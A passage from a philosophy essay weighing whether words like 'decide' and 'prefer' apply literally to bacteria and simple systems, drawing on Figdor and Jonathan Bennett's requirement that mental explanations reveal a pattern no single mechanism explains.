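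Figdor suggests a new verb for the human way of preferring, which would make the split permanent. Languages differ in what they put into a single verb. Cantonese has a verb that means roughly "falsely believe", whereas English needs an adverb. The objector can likewise use an English adverb and say that someone "freely decided".

An objector might ask why we shouldn't instead keep "prefer" for people and coin a new verb for neurons. Figdor can answer that people tend to use the more general verb even when a more specific one is available. In one study she cites, 59 of 64 people described a pictured action as "eating", although English also has verbs such as "munching". But munching is clearly a way of eating, whereas the objector denies that human preferring is a special way of doing something neurons also do. A new verb for human preferring would therefore be a good way to record the result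 if Figdor is right, but it gives the objector no reason to think she is.

### A condition that does some work

An objector who feels that bacteria and thermostats must lack something may find a better way to say what it is in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (not the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett, who wrote with Hacker). Bennett argues that we are entitled to explain what something does by its thoughts and wants when these explanations reveal a pattern that no single mechanism explains.

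A thermostat fails this requirement. Its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, which explains everything we might explain by saying that it wants to keep the room at 68 and thinks that switching on the heating will do so. An animal hunting for food, by contrast, may run, dig, climb, swim or keep still, in response to something it saw, smelled or heard. In each case, the animal had evidence that a certain movement would get it food, and it made that movement. Someone who knows this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit somehow, without knowing which muscles it will use.

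Bennett's requirement is a matter of degree. The case for thoughts and wants goes from weak to strong as the number of different mechanisms behind one pattern rises from a handful to thousands. He thinks this matches how people react to discoveries about animals. For example, a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue seems to want the fly, but we would probably say "Oh, so that's all it was!" if we learned that a simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement explained the whole catch.

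Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its thoughts when scientists discovered the mechanism. Bennett replied that his requirement concerns whether there is a single mechanism, not whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still have thoughts and wants. Bennett answered that this depends on what sets off the movement. He is willing to deny that the creature has thoughts if one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, but if many different clues can produce the movement, the creature meets his requirement.

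Bennett's requirement has an advantage over the free will condition because it comes with an account of what we would lose without the psychological explanation. We would no longer see what the animal's digging and climbing had in common. An objector who requires free will has yet to say what we can explain by using the word "decide" for a free agent that we couldn't explain by using it for an unfree one.

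How to count mechanisms is less clear. A chess program uses the same search procedure in every position, which suggests one mechanism, although the positions in which it moves its queen may have nothing simple in common except that the move scores well. The requirement also concerns only thoughts and wants, and deciding may involve more, such as having been unsure what to do. A system that failed the requirement would probably not decide anything, but meeting it might not be enough.

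Figdor (2022), in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, proposes another replacement for the human standard. She argues that scientists should distinguish cognitive abilities as comparative biologists distinguish traits, by their place in evolutionary history. A bat's wing and a human arm are versions of the same limb because both come from a common ancestor's limb, while a fly's wing has a separate origin. On this approach, resemblance to human deciding wouldn't be enough to show that an animal had the same ability. The approach would help less with a chess program, which has no place in the family tree of living things.

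### The bacterium again

The table applies these methods to the sentence "The bacterium decides to keep swimming".

| Method | Does the bacterium decide? | Where free will comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Figdor's default | The sentence is literal, but may be false | The objector must argue for requiring it |
| Same test for people | Depends on the standard we choose | Nobody has shown an open future in either case |
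| Taking free will away | No direct answer, because it isn't a clear case | Only control by reasons seems hard to remove |
| No-Core view | Perhaps, as an untypical case | It may be typical without being required |
| Barring the word | It decides₁ but probably doesn't decide₂ | It belongs to one meaning only |
| New verb | Perhaps, but not in the human way | It belongs to the new verb |
| Bennett's requirement | Probably not | It plays no part |

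Bennett's requirement is the least favourable because the bacterium's climb seems to need only one mechanism, which links a change in concentration to how often the cell tumbles. *E. coli* also responds to other chemicals, but if they all work by changing how often it tumbles, the case that it has thoughts and wants remains weak. The case is stronger on García Rodríguez's view because flexible behaviour counts as support even if the mechanism behind it is simple.

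The methods disagree about the bacterium, but they agree on two things. First, anyone who argues that the bacterium can't decide because it lacks free will has to say which kind of free will they mean and argue that deciding requires it. Second, the answers depend on how the bacterium works, such as whether it compares alternatives and whether its response to sugar depends on anything besides the sugar. Biologists can investigate this without knowing whether the bacterium has free will.

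The methods are also more useful together. The biologist and the objector could begin by describing the bacterium without the word "decide", to see whether they still disagree about it. If they do, they could use clear human cases to work out what deciding involves, then look for those features in people and bacteria, using the same standard of evidence for both. For example, they could put well-fed and starved bacteria in the same sugar gradient and see whether both move up it in the same way.
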